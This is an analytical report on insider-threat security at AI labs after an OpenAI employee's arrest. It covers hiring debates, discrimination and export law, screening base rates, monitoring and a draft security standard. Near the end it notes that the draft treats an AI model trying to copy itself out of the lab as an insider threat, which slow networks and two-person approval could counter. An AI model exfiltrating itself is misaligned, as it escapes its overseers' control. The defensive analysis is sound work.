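Everyone at OpenAI heard about the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging a conference room, whereas few employees hear an FBI briefing. Goswami (2026), in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, took the FBI's speed and public announcement as signs that the stakes were high for the government and the labs. Employees soon discussed on the company's Slack whether the Trump administration might press OpenAI not to hire foreign nationals, one of them told the Washington Post. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes the Post's report at length.

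Palmer Luckey, chief executive of the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, an investor at Sequoia, argued again on X that the industry should focus on hiring American citizens. Maguire accused Silicon Valley of "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft". In 2024, Sequoia had reportedly given the milder advice to vet staff.

Maguire has a point about naivety if the stories about Starbucks and the shared repository are true, but hiring citizens is a poor remedy. Ahmad Abouammo was an American citizen when he passed Twitter users' information to Saudi officials, and Alfozan has not been convicted of anything or charged with spying. Luckey's company is also a special case because weapons makers handle military technology that export rules already keep from most foreigners.

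OpenAI had argued the opposite six months earlier. At an event on Capitol Hill in April 2026, Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of its national security team, called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and asked for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for them. She estimated that a significant number of OpenAI's employees were not citizens, including some Chinese nationals, and said that only half of the world's 300 top AI researchers were American. By her figures, a lab that hired only citizens would be competing with other American employers for about 150 of those researchers.

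Mulligan was speaking for a company that benefits from easier immigration, and any list of the top 300 researchers depends on who draws it up. But her proposal would help security officials in one way, because researchers who became citizens could apply for clearances and the government could then vet them by its usual methods. Citizenship would not change their family ties, which worry people like Maguire.

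*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who say AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. Such controls fit the allegations against Alfozan better than a nationality rule does, since a lab could restrict who can enter rooms or see calendars regardless of nationality.

### Did official warnings cause the changes?

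No public evidence links a particular change at a lab to a particular FBI or NCSC briefing. The strongest argument that the briefings had an influence is the timing of the screening that the Financial Times reported in June 2024. Saxena notes that the screening followed two years of escalating warnings from Washington, and the Five Eyes security chiefs had addressed Silicon Valley eight months before the report. But the Ding case alone would have given Google enough reason for the screening.

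OpenAI employees had warned the company before the security chiefs came to Stanford. According to AsiaOne, some raised concerns before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. After a hacker got into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an employee, wrote to the board that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign theft. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for leaking information, which he considers a political pretext. If years of complaints from colleagues who knew the systems in detail changed so little, a general talk from an FBI agent is unlikely to have changed much more on its own.

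The transfer of OpenAI's engineers in August 2026 happened weeks before anyone found the recording device, so the arrest cannot explain it. By then, OpenAI had received a letter from two senators, seen the Five Eyes bulletin on fake recruiters and watched the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign staff. Any of these could have influenced the decision, as could the improvement in AI agents that can search through code.

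Job counts also don't show whether official warnings led to the hiring. The data company Revelio Labs counted 22 insider-threat openings at OpenAI in 2026, up from nine in 2025. That is about 2.4 times as many, roughly the same increase as at Anthropic. OpenAI found a bug in its conference room and Anthropic did not, so the similar growth suggests that both companies were mainly responding to something they had in common. That could be official warnings, but it could also be the value of their models or their overall growth, since a company that hires more people will probably hire more security staff too.

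虎嗅网 describes the figures as recruitment, while Ma's earlier article treated Anthropic's figures as people hired. Some of the positions counted may be unfilled, since a former Secret Service agent said that both companies were struggling to fill such posts.

Rivalry between companies explains some of the secrecy. Meta's closed building keeps out other Meta employees, who might talk to friends at a competitor or leave for one. Competition can also weaken security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because they fear falling behind more than they fear even the country's greatest adversaries.

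Other parts of the government have also had an influence. The strictest restriction on foreign staff so far, the export order of June 2026, came from the dispute over Anthropic's safeguards. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the company would not pause its release of the models. Military agencies also warn about recruitment, and *Your Next Insider Threat May Start with a Job Application* (Ouellette, 2026) cites officials at the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center and the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency. A lab that changed its checks after hearing from these officials would have responded to the government, but not to the FBI.

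The FBI's influence is easiest to see in the people labs hire. Mahairas already knew how the bureau thinks about insiders, and the newer job advertisements list contact with the government as part of the work. Whether this counts as outreach depends partly on the definition, because a former agent who introduces a check he learned at the bureau extends the FBI's influence to the company without the FBI giving any advice.

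Official warnings probably helped persuade labs to take insider threats seriously and made former intelligence officers more attractive hires. But thefts, leaks and competition are enough to explain most of the specific changes.

### What data would show it

Dates would help most in determining whether FBI briefings influenced lab policies. If the FBI published the month in which it briefed each lab, and labs gave outside researchers the dates of their policy changes, the researchers could check whether changes tended to follow briefings. They could also compare labs that the FBI briefed early with those it briefed late. Neither the FBI nor the labs would have to reveal what agents said.

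In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) used leading labs' public job advertisements to infer which products the labs were developing and where they expected difficulties. A similar study of security could count how many advertised research jobs require citizenship or a clearance each month. A sudden rise after an official warning would suggest that the warning had influenced hiring, particularly if the lab had won no new government contract at the time. But this count would miss applicants whom managers quietly pass over.

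To detect a small drop in offers to foreign researchers after an FBI warning, researchers would need application and offer figures from several labs, broken down by citizenship and place of education. Suppose a lab receives 1,000 applications a year from qualified foreign researchers and normally makes offers to 5 percent of them, or 50 people. After a warning, the rate falls to 4 percent, or 40 people. Chance alone often moves the yearly number by that much, so the lab's own managers could not tell whether anything had changed. If five labs of that size pooled their records, offers would fall from 250 to 200, and chance would produce a drop that large only about once in a hundred years. The researchers would still have to compare the drop with offers to similar American applicants, in case the labs were hiring fewer people overall.

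## What does US law let an employer do with such a warning?

A lab that made fewer offers to foreign researchers after an FBI warning could be breaking the law, even if the warning was accurate. Private employers can generally turn someone down for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so a lab may reject an applicant who lied about a second job or takes money from a foreign military programme. But federal law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin and, for many workers, by citizenship. Export rules also require labs to keep some foreign staff away from certain technology. Employers have often confused these rules, and several have paid penalties for it.

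### National origin and the security exception

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to most private employers with 15 or more employees, according to Proskauer's *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination*. These employers may not refuse to hire people, dismiss them or give them worse conditions because of race or national origin. The law protects foreigners working in the United States as well as citizens. Employers also may not "limit, segregate, or classify" staff on those grounds, so a lab that moved all its Chinese-born engineers to less sensitive work could be violating Title VII.

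Under the U.S. Code, a rejected applicant can win by proving that origin was "a motivating factor", even if the lab had other reasons too. If the lab proves that it would have rejected the person anyway, the applicant can still get a court declaration and legal fees, but no damages.

Title VII's national security exception lets an employer reject an applicant who has not met a security requirement that a federal statute or presidential order imposes on the job or on access to the workplace. The usual example is a job that needs a security clearance. An FBI briefing is not such a requirement, so a briefing alone does not trigger the exception.

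Official guidance doesn't widen the exception. The national security rule of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, excuses employers only for turning away people who don't meet the statute's requirements (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on National Origin Discrimination* (2016) lists security screening among the employment decisions it covers. A lab's checks therefore aren't exempt from discrimination law just because its security team runs them.

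Another clause removes Title VII's protection from members of the Communist Party of the United States and of groups that a federal board ordered to register as communist organisations. The board closed in 1973, and the clause does not mention the Chinese Communist Party. An employer who rejects someone for belonging to the Chinese Communist Party is not necessarily discriminating by national origin, but one who assumes that someone is a member because they were born in China probably is.

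A lab might instead adopt a rule that doesn't mention origin, such as rejecting anyone with close relatives in China. Such a rule would mostly exclude applicants of Chinese origin, and Title VII also restricts rules with this kind of unequal effect, called disparate impact. The lab would have to show that the rule is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, which would be easier for a job that gives someone the ability to copy model weights than for one writing advertisements. Even then, the lab could lose if the applicant identified a less discriminatory measure that would work as well, such as tighter limits on copying, and the lab refused to adopt it.

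### Citizenship

Title VII doesn't generally prohibit discrimination based on citizenship. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that a company could refuse to hire a Mexican citizen for not being a US citizen, as long as it wasn't using citizenship to exclude people of Mexican origin. Congress partly closed this gap in 1986 by amending the Immigration and Nationality Act. The amendment, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, bars employers with four or more employees from rejecting or dismissing a "protected individual" because of citizenship status.

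Protected individuals include American citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. Permanent residents usually become eligible for citizenship after five years, and they lose this protection if they don't apply within six months of becoming eligible. People on work visas don't have it, though Title VII still protects them from discrimination based on national origin.

An employer may choose workers by citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or if the Attorney General decides that it is essential for doing business with the government. An employer may also prefer an American citizen to a non-citizen when the two are equally qualified. This second exception applies only to a choice between two people, so it doesn't allow a lab to limit a job advertisement to citizens.

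The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), a fact sheet for employers, also limits the exception to requirements in laws, regulations, government contracts and executive orders. Informal briefings and public bulletins are none of these, so an agent's advice to be cautious about Chinese applicants does not create a legal requirement.

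The lab has more freedom if the agent describes what a particular person did. Suppose the agent reports that an applicant is hiding a paid post at a Chinese military university. The lab can ask about it and reject the applicant for lying, provided it would do the same to someone who hid a job in France. The lab is in a weaker position if the agent gives only a name, because a court might later ask whether the lab would have acted on so little information about someone born in Ohio.

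### When foreign staff need an export licence

When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most commercial technology. Whether the company needs a licence depends on the technology and the person's nationality. Technology that the company has already published is generally outside the rules.

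Most lab employees will never need to see or generate controlled information, according to Just Security. Those who do are most likely to be people who test unreleased models for dangerous knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. For some controlled technology, licence exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers nationals of China. The lab must therefore apply for a separate licence for each Chinese employee and include a résumé, which officials use to judge whether the technology might end up elsewhere. They can approve the application with conditions, and the lab must keep the employee away from the controlled work until they decide.

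The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology, are stricter than the EAR, and the department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A lab cannot always predict whether a model's answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR, so Just Security suggests keeping these employees out of tests designed to draw out weapons-related answers. It does not suggest keeping them off the models in general.

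One section of the ITAR permits some transfers to foreign employees if their company screens them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties, so nationality isn't always decisive. That section mainly concerns foreign companies that receive American defence technology. A lab in California can use the same test, but the section doesn't give it permission to make a transfer. The test also counts continuing contact with a country's nationals, which could include a researcher's weekly call to her parents.

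These rules limit access to technology, and an employer who treats them as limits on hiring misreads them. The Justice Department's fact sheet states that the EAR and the ITAR "don't contain employment or hiring requirements". Even the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic, which was binding while it lasted, restricted who could use two models, not whom the company could employ.

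### Employers who misread the export rules

Companies may think it easier to avoid employing non-US persons altogether than to risk an export violation, according to JD Supra's *Anti-Discrimination Concerns in Light of U.S. Export Control Compliance Requirements*. The penalties encourage this because they are much heavier for export violations than for discrimination. Someone who wilfully breaks the Commerce Department's rules can face 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. The basic civil penalty for a first case of citizenship discrimination is $250 to $2,000 for each person affected, before adjustments for inflation, though a judge can also order the employer to hire the person and pay lost wages.

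The Justice Department has nevertheless pursued several employers. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay $132,000 after limiting a document-review project to American citizens because it had misunderstood the ITAR. As of July 2024, the department was still investigating companies that made similar mistakes, according to Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under U.S. Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024).

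The best-known settlement is with General Motors, which agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000. The U.S. Department of Justice found that, until at least September 2021, the company required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. It didn't need to see one, because export rules treat permanent residents as US persons whatever passport they hold. For almost two years, the company also combined its export check with its check on permission to work, which led it to demand unnecessary documents from new employees who weren't citizens. The company admitted no wrongdoing and pointed out that there had been "no formal determination" of discrimination, according to Firstpost's *US, General Motors settle immigration based discrimination claims against non-US citizens*.

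The department's largest dispute of this kind was with SpaceX. In August 2023 the department sued, alleging that between 2018 and 2022 SpaceX discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and refused to hire them because of their citizenship status. According to the suit, SpaceX wrongly claimed that export rules allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. Refugees and people with asylum are US persons too, so no rule required SpaceX to exclude them.

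SpaceX denied discriminating and argued that the administrative judges who hear such cases held their posts unconstitutionally. A federal judge in Texas halted the case on that ground in November 2023. In February 2025, a month after President Trump returned to office with Musk as an adviser, the department dropped the case. No judge decided whether SpaceX had discriminated. The law stayed the same, but other employers could reasonably conclude that the new administration was less interested in enforcing it for refugees.

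### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The EEOC's current priority is discrimination against Americans. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, has accused many employers of preferring visa holders and other immigrants, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The EEOC, DOJ, and DOL Amplify National Origin Discrimination*. In November 2025 the EEOC published a one-page document, *Discrimination Against American Workers Is Against the Law*. Its longer 2016 guidance was still in effect then.

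On 4 June 2026 the EEOC approved an enforcement plan that moves it away from disparate-impact cases. Five days later the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. Fourteen states have said they will keep enforcing their own civil-rights laws on the basis of disparate impact, according to Ogletree Deakins' *Workplace Language Rules and the EEOC’s Renewed Focus*. The EEOC's leaders in Washington must now also approve every new lawsuit, so regional offices have less freedom to bring a case that doesn't match the plan.

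The EEOC has already acted on its new priority in Silicon Valley. It is suing a recruiting agency that allegedly failed to refer an American applicant for a job at a Mountain View company and suggested that only non-Americans need apply, according to *Recruiter for Mountain View company sued over alleged discrimination against American worker* (Bensen, 2026). The case could also be a warning to labs that want to avoid Chinese applicants. Title VII applies to recruiters whichever group they exclude, and a lab is still bound by it when an agency screens applicants on the lab's behalf.

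A Chinese researcher whom a lab rejects over family ties can therefore expect less help from the federal government than a few years ago, and would probably need to sue or go to a state agency. Title VII has not changed. Troutman Pepper Locke's *EEOC’s 2026 National Enforcement Plan and Related Actions* (2026) warns that blanket citizenship preferences may still create liability under federal and state law, even though the EEOC is expected to rescind its 1980 guidelines on national origin.

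Because of the shift, a cautious lawyer for a lab with many visa holders will also worry about complaints that the lab favours foreigners. That gives the lab the same incentive as a spy warning does, to hire fewer visa holders. Naturalised citizens are American workers, so a policy of protecting American workers should help them. But a naturalised engineer whom a lab distrusts for being born in Shanghai doesn't obviously fit Lucas's examples, which, as Ogletree Deakins reports them, are about people who lose their jobs to guest workers or face harassment for speaking English.

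### California's right to see the report

Most leading American labs are based in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act covers background reports that an outside company prepares on someone's character, reputation or way of life. An employer who wants such a report must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission and let the applicant have a copy. If the employer breaks these rules, the applicant can sue for actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater.

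Lyons, the former CIA officer, cited this law as an example when he asked Congress to override state limits on foreign-influence checks. He argued that the law in effect prevents companies from running these checks, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". His concern is reasonable, because a spy who read the report would learn which contacts the investigators had found and which they had missed.

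But the law does not forbid the check, and the right to a copy helps innocent applicants correct mistakes. Many Chinese researchers have the same name when it is written in Latin letters, so an investigator searching lists of talent-programme members could easily report on the wrong person. The FBI's case against Anming Hu, the Tennessee professor whom a judge acquitted, initially relied on a machine translation. An applicant can point out such an error, which a lab's security team may miss if nobody on it reads Chinese.

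The law also has an exemption that addresses part of Lyons's complaint. Employers don't have to give notice or get permission when they order a report because they suspect its subject of wrongdoing. A lab could use this exemption if it found unexplained uploads in an employee's logs, but not if it had only heard a general warning about China, because it wouldn't suspect anyone in particular.

To keep the reports secret, Congress would have to change the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act as well as override California's law. The Act normally requires an employer to give an applicant a copy of an outside company's background report before rejecting them because of it.

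Just Security proposes a narrower override, limited to California's procedural rules and to certain sensitive AI jobs. It also suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. That would protect secret sources, but if officials had confused two people with the same name, neither the lab nor the applicant would see the evidence needed to catch the mistake.

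### Three applicants for one job

Suppose a lab in San Francisco wants to hire someone to test an unreleased model. About a tenth of the work is trying to get controlled weapons information out of the model, and no government contract is involved. A week earlier, an FBI agent told the lab's security chief that Chinese and Saudi intelligence were interested in people in such jobs. Three equally qualified people apply. Mei is an American citizen who was born in China, Faisal is a Saudi citizen with permanent residence, and Jun is a Chinese citizen on a work visa.

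The lab may ask all three whether they have permission to work in the United States and whether they need a visa sponsor. Because the job involves controlled information, the lab may also ask each of them for proof that they are a US person. The Justice Department advises employers to explain why they are asking and to keep this check separate from Form I-9, which verifies permission to work. Questions about second jobs or money from foreign governments are also fairly safe if everyone must answer them. If the lab asked only Mei about relatives in China, she could use that as evidence of discrimination.

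| | Mei, citizen born in China | Faisal, Saudi permanent resident | Jun, Chinese citizen on a work visa |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the lab restrict access under export rules? | No | No | Yes, for controlled information that requires a licence |
| May it refuse because of citizenship status? | No | Usually not, but it may prefer an equally qualified citizen | Immigration law allows it, but other laws may not |
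| May it refuse because of national origin? | No | No | No |
| Does the FBI briefing change any of this? | No | No | No |

Mei has the strongest position. Under export rules, she can see anything a colleague born in Boston can see. The lab may also legally choose her over Faisal and Jun because she is a citizen and they are not, which might surprise a security chief who left the briefing worried mainly about China.

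Faisal's position depends partly on when he became eligible for citizenship. If that was two years ago and he never applied, he is no longer a protected individual under immigration law, and the lab could turn him down for not being a citizen. He would still count as a US person under export rules, so the lab couldn't claim it needed a licence for him. It also couldn't reject him for being Saudi, even if its managers had just read about the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI.

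Jun could do about nine tenths of the job without a licence. The lab would need one before he saw information controlled under the EAR, and the State Department would almost certainly refuse one for military data. The lab would struggle to explain why the export rules stopped it from hiring him if a colleague could easily take over the weapons tests, but it would have a much better reason for turning him down if the whole job consisted of such tests, because he could not legally do the work.

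The lab could also refuse to sponsor visas for anyone. That policy would be safer than accepting British engineers and rejecting Chinese ones, but it would still carry some risk. Federal courts in California have read section 1981, a civil-rights law from the 1860s, as barring some discrimination against non-citizens. California's employment rules also restrict discrimination by immigration status unless federal immigration law requires it.

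The answers would change if the job were part of a classified contract. The lab could turn down Faisal and Jun because non-citizens can't normally get a clearance. It could make Mei's offer conditional on a clearance and withdraw it if the government refused her one. Title VII's security exception would then protect the lab, and Mei would have little chance of challenging the refusal, because courts rarely review the government's reasons for denying a clearance.

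## How well can screening find an insider, and at what cost?

A lab can legally vet its staff, but insiders are so rare that even a good check will mostly flag honest people. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of them insiders, and runs a check that catches 80 percent of insiders and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. The check finds four of the five insiders but also flags about 100 honest employees, so only about 4 percent of the people it flags are insiders.

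A flagged employee has about a one in 26 chance of being guilty, even though the check clears 98 percent of honest staff. A manager who hears the 98 percent figure could easily treat a flag as near proof of guilt. Ignoring how rare something is when judging a test result is called the base-rate fallacy.

The 2 percent error rate is probably too low. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a similar example for lie-detector tests, with ten spies among 10,000 government employees. The example assumes a more accurate test than the research supported. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail, about 16 percent of the total. If they set it so that only 39 loyal employees failed, eight of the ten spies would pass. The council concluded that lie-detector tests were not accurate enough for federal agencies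 to rely on when screening employees.

Federal law bars most private employers from giving staff lie-detector tests. But with any check that scores people, a stricter threshold catches more insiders and also accuses more honest people. AI labs don't publish error rates for their own checks, so outsiders can't tell how accurate those checks are.

A second check can clear most of the honest people flagged by the first. If the 104 people flagged at the invented company went through another check with the same error rates, about three insiders and two honest people would still be flagged. But this works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both flag people for having family in China, an honest engineer who fails the first will probably fail the second too. The National Research Council thought that combining methods should improve detection, but it found no serious research on doing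 so.

False alarms also take up time. Suppose each investigation takes 40 hours and keeps the employee away from sensitive work for two months. The investigations would occupy two people for a year and disrupt about 17 years of honest employees' normal work. A lab with secrets worth billions might reasonably accept that to catch four thieves if suspicion ended with the investigation, but it often lasts longer. Prosecutors dropped every charge against the physicist Xiaoxing Xi, but the case left him with no savings and enormous legal fees, according to HSToday. The council advised that if agencies used lie detectors at all, a failed test should only trigger an investigation and never be the basis for a decision about someone's job.

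### Nationality as a filter

Suppose a quarter of the company's staff, 1,250 people, come from one country, and each is three times as likely to be an insider as a colleague from elsewhere. This ratio is also invented, and nobody has measured the real one. The group would contain half the insiders, or two and a half on average, and 99.8 percent of its members would be innocent.

| Whom the company checks | Insiders caught, on average | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who are insiders |
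|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 staff | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Only the 1,250 from one country | 2 | 25 | 7% |
| Only the 200 with the most sensitive access, if one is an insider | 0.8 | 4 | 17% |

Nationality carries some information in this example, since the group contains twice as many insiders as 1,250 people picked at random. But a company that checked only this group would miss the other half of the insiders. If it refused to hire anyone from the country, it would lose about 500 honest employees for every insider it kept out. Even if people from that country were ten times as likely as everyone else to be insiders, 99.7 percent of them would be innocent, and about a quarter of the insiders would come from elsewhere.

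If a foreign intelligence service learned that a lab screened only its Chinese staff, it could try to recruit a Canadian instead.

Checking the 200 people with the most sensitive access produces about four false alarms, few enough for investigators to examine each one carefully. Four insiders would remain elsewhere in the company, but they would have much less to steal if the company's access limits worked.

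The "foreign person" category in export law is also a poor filter, because it excludes permanent residents such as Abdulrahman Alfozan, who is awaiting trial over the recording device at OpenAI.

### What vetting misses

Much of the public data on spies concerns American citizens, most of whom took government secrets. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, examined 209 people involved in espionage-related offences, including a few, such as Edward Snowden, whom no court has tried. Of these, 67 began in 1990 or later:

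- Half were at least 40 years old when they began.
- Thirty-seven already held a security clearance, so the government had vetted them.
- About 41 percent were recruits and the rest volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of the 27 recruits, and friends or relatives recruited the other 11.
- Nineteen, or 28 percent, were stopped before they passed on any information, but 34 passed information for at least a year.

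A check at hiring can't detect a decision to spy that an employee makes years later. An earlier study from the same Pentagon research centre, published in 2002, found that very few people seek access to secrets with the intention of spying. It recommended focusing on reassessing experienced staff instead of new applicants, according to History News Network. Suppose one of the five insiders at the invented company planned the theft before applying, and the other four decided to steal after they were hired. A hiring check that catches 80 percent of people with such plans would stop only 16 percent of the company's insiders.

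Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer with a top-secret clearance, was 59 when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defence conference in 2011. They became lovers, and he gave her classified information. His clearance required him to report foreign contacts, but he listed her under a masculine version of her name. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to more than seven years in prison. Reporting rules help honest employees get advice early, but someone already passing on secrets will probably lie.

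Government vetting can also miss a planted insider. Ana Montes travelled secretly to Cuba in 1985 for intelligence training, which included practice lie-detector tests. She became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba, and had reported to Havana for 17 years by the time of her arrest in 2001. She pleaded guilty to espionage.

These cases don't prove that vetting is useless, because Herbig could study only people who came to public attention, not applicants whom the government rejected or people who never applied because they expected to fail. Millions of Americans hold clearances, and very few are known to have spied. Vetting may be part of the reason, but nobody can measure its effect without knowing what the rejected applicants would have done.

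### What monitoring can catch

Thefts of company secrets are a closer match for the risk at AI labs. Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013), in *Spotlight On*, examined 29 cases in which insiders used computers to steal from organisations in the United States for the benefit of a foreign one. Of the 21 cases in which they knew the insider's computer access, 11 involved an insider with permission to use the stolen material, six involved one with an account but no permission to see that material, and four involved one with no authorised access, who used methods such as bribing colleagues or stealing passwords.

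None of the insiders is known to have used malicious software or exploited a technical flaw. Most stole while still employed, shortly before they resigned or took another job, and 27 of the 29 tried to hide what they had done. Collins and colleagues therefore recommend that employers follow a proper exit procedure, monitor data that leaves the network, and give employees only the access they need.

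Monitoring has a base-rate problem too. Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are what limits the performance of an intrusion detection system. Suppose the invented company's software wrongly flags one employee in 1,000 each working day. With 5,000 staff, that means five false alarms a day, or about 1,250 a year. If all five insiders stole files that year and the software detected every theft, only one alarm in 251 would be real.

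The company could narrow its search using the pattern that Collins and colleagues found. If 500 people leave each year and investigators review only their last 20 working days, the same software would produce about ten false alarms a year. Investigators could easily handle that number, and the rule would apply to everyone who resigns, wherever they were born. This approach would suit a case like that of Xiaolang Zhang, who took Apple's files as he was leaving. It would be less useful against someone like Linwei Ding, who copied files at Google for about a year and stayed for months afterwards.

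Monitoring might also deter people. *Lessons From the FBI's Insider Threat Program* (Schneier, 2013) describes how the FBI reminded staff that it has rules on data and watches how they use it. An official called these reminders "rumble strips". One reader objected that treating employees this way will make them resentful and so more likely to turn against their company. Both effects are plausible. The National Research Council thought that lie-detector tests, though inaccurate, probably deter some people who believe in them.

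None of this research compares similar companies with and without monitoring. A lab can use it to decide where to look, but not to estimate how many thefts monitoring would prevent.

### How graduated access works

Companies that handle export-controlled technology have long used technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see what and under which conditions. The Commerce Department expects the plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation, according to Just Security. Other companies record who opened a controlled file, but AI models can generate controlled information on demand, so Just Security suggests that labs log employees' prompts and the models' responses.

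Under its proposal, the depth of vetting depends on an employee's access. For most employees, a lab would only check their legal status and search for their names on government lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would also face a review of their foreign contacts, travel and business ties. The few who can move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the lab would keep checking them for as long as they had that access.

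The federal government similarly grades its own jobs. Under ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), agencies must rate the risk and sensitivity of each position and may not discriminate unlawfully in vetting.

For the most sensitive jobs, Just Security suggests adapting SEAD-4, the guidelines federal officials use to decide who may hold a clearance. The guidelines cover concerns such as foreign influence, foreign preference, debts and criminal conduct, and list circumstances that can reduce each one. For example, a cousin the applicant hasn't spoken to in years matters less than a brother in a foreign army.

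SEAD-4 requires officials to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. This rule would transfer badly to a company because, when insiders are rare, most people in doubtful cases are innocent. A lab could respond to doubt by keeping someone away from the model weights while letting them continue other research.

A simpler approach is to list disqualifying conduct. IANA's *KSK Personnel Security Policy* governs the few people trusted with a cryptographic key that helps secure the internet's address system. It rules out anyone convicted of perjury in the past five years, or ever convicted of using computers to commit a crime. An employer can apply such a list evenly, but it catches only people with criminal convictions.

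The most detailed plan for AI labs is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the labs. It describes protection against the most capable states, the highest of the five levels on RAND's security scale. Reviews have reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic at about level three or lower.

The draft would give every job one of five sensitivity levels. All staff would complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances, and the lab would also interview people at the top two levels and their references. Employees at the third level and above would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at the fourth and above would also have to report their travel. The lab would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months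 at the highest.

Checking employees repeatedly is better than checking them once at hiring, but it leaves gaps. Ding did his copying in about a year, so he could have done all of it between two checks. False alarms also build up. If each round wrongly flags 2 percent of honest people at random, then after five rounds about 19 of 200 honest employees will have been flagged at least once. In practice, the same people might be flagged every time because their families still live abroad.

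The draft relies on more than vetting. An engineer can't move a model to another data centre alone, because any operation on the weights needs two authorised people, at least one of whom must hold the highest level. Two such people must also be present in the rooms where staff can reach the protected network, and anyone without that level needs an escort. The connection out of the most protected area is deliberately slow, so large transfers must go on encrypted drives.

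A slow connection helps protect model weights. In a hypothetical case, copying one terabyte of weights over a connection that carries one megabit per second would take about 93 days, while a 100-kilobyte document describing a new training method would take less than a second. RAND points out that the insights behind AI progress are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, which makes them far harder to contain than weights. Limits on access can therefore protect a finished model much better than the knowledge of how to build the next one.

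Two-person approval reduces the lab's dependence on judging character. If two of its 200 most trusted people were insiders and the system chose the second approver at random, a request from one would go to the other only about once in 200 times. But a busy colleague who approves everything without reading it would be almost as useful to a thief. The draft also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as an insider threat, which background checks can't address but a slow network connection might.

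Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is "inherently limited" and may not be enough against a capable state without government help. They leave open how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard and how much monitoring California's privacy laws would allow. Labs can't order security clearances for their staff on their own because, according to RAND, an employee must have a government sponsor and need access to classified information. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop these protections, with personnel security as one of its five parts.

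The burden would be heaviest for small companies. INSA wants the government to publish a rulebook for organisations outside classified work, modelled on the one for defence contractors and including an inspection checklist. But it concedes that background checks may be too expensive for small firms. It also cites a finding that the number of small businesses in the defence industry fell by 40 percent over ten years, a decline that a federal commission blamed on regulation combined with economic pressure. A startup with 15 employees would struggle to spare two people to approve each transfer.

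### Should family abroad count?

There is a serious argument for considering an employee's ties to particular countries. Some governments threaten people's relatives, and an engineer whose parents live under one can face pressure that most of her colleagues never will. In 22 of the 29 thefts that Collins and colleagues studied, the insider sought to benefit an organisation or government in their country of birth. According to a Secrecy News report on a 2008 update of the Pentagon centre's research, 65 percent of American spies were native-born. The other 35 percent were presumably naturalised citizens, who make up less than a tenth of American citizens.

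These figures suggest that foreign ties are more common among known spies than among Americans overall, but they don't show how much riskier a lab's foreign-born staff are. Collins and colleagues chose cases in which a foreign organisation benefited, and people with ties to a country are better placed to find a buyer or a job there. A sample of thefts for American competitors would look very different. The 2008 figure also means that a filter for foreign-born citizens would have missed about two-thirds of the spies.

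Ties also matter much less once a lab has evidence of what someone did. In the nationality example, an employee from the higher-risk country has a one in 500 chance of being an insider and a colleague from elsewhere has a one in 1,500 chance, so without further evidence both are almost certainly innocent. Suppose that half of insiders upload confidential files to a private account, but only one in 1,000 honest employees does. If investigators find such an upload, the chance that the person responsible is an insider rises to about 50 percent if it was the employee from the higher-risk country and about 25 percent if it was the colleague. The lab should investigate in either case.

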